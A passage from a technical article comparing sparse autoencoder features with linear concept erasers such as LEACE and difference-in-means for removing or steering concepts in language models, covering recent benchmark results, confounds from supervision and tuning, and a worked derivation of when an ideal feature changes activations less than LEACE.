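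The scores also measure the model's answers after the edit, not whether a newly trained probe could still read the concept from the activations. The concept may remain readable, especially after partial suppression.

### Have newer results changed the ranking?

Research from 2026 has not shown that SAEs beat the simple erasers. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested SAEs on synthetic activations in which every concept is linear by construction. The SAEs still made poor probes, so language models alone cannot explain their poor results. A more powerful encoder did not fix this; it improved reconstruction by exploiting chance overlaps between features, without finding the true ones.

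Another result suggests that training an SAE may not be necessary even to beat individual neurons. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compared a trained SAE on Gemma 3-4B with groups of raw activation coordinates found without training. On TPP, removal with enough of these groups was as clean as with the SAE, and it was cleaner at the largest number tested. This evidence depends on TPP, which Chanin found unreliable. Chanin also cites Korznikov and colleagues, who reported that random features matched trained SAEs at editing a model's behaviour.

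All these rankings are hard to interpret because the methods use different supervision. An SAE trains on hundreds of millions of tokens without labels, while difference-in-means can use a few hundred labelled examples. If a researcher chooses SAE features by description alone, a loss to difference-in-means may be due to bad descriptions. If the researcher chooses them with labels, the SAE no longer has the advantage of not needing labels for the concept, and both methods should get the same labelled examples.

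Tuning can matter as much. AxBench gave each steering method 14 possible strengths, chose the best one for each concept on half of the instructions, and tested it on the other half. Removal methods have other settings, such as how many features to zero and how far to reduce them. Trying many settings for an SAE and one layer for difference-in-means would favour the SAE.

A good SAE feature could still do less damage than LEACE. Suppose a concept occurs in a fraction $p$ of examples, and one feature is active exactly when the concept is present and always adds $\delta$. Zeroing the feature makes the class means equal and leaves examples without the concept unchanged, so the mean squared change is $p\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. By the earlier formula, the mean squared change for LEACE is $p(1-p)\lVert\delta\rVert^2/R^2$, where $R^2$ measures how well a linear regression predicts the label. The feature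 therefore does less damage whenever $R^2<1-p$.

For a concept in 5% of examples with $R^2=0.5$, the feature would change the activations by $0.05\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ and LEACE by $0.095\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. The feature would change them less because its threshold leaves the other 95% of examples unchanged. This requires a feature that detects the concept perfectly, but the features that Wu and colleagues chose with labels detected concepts slightly less well than difference-in-means.
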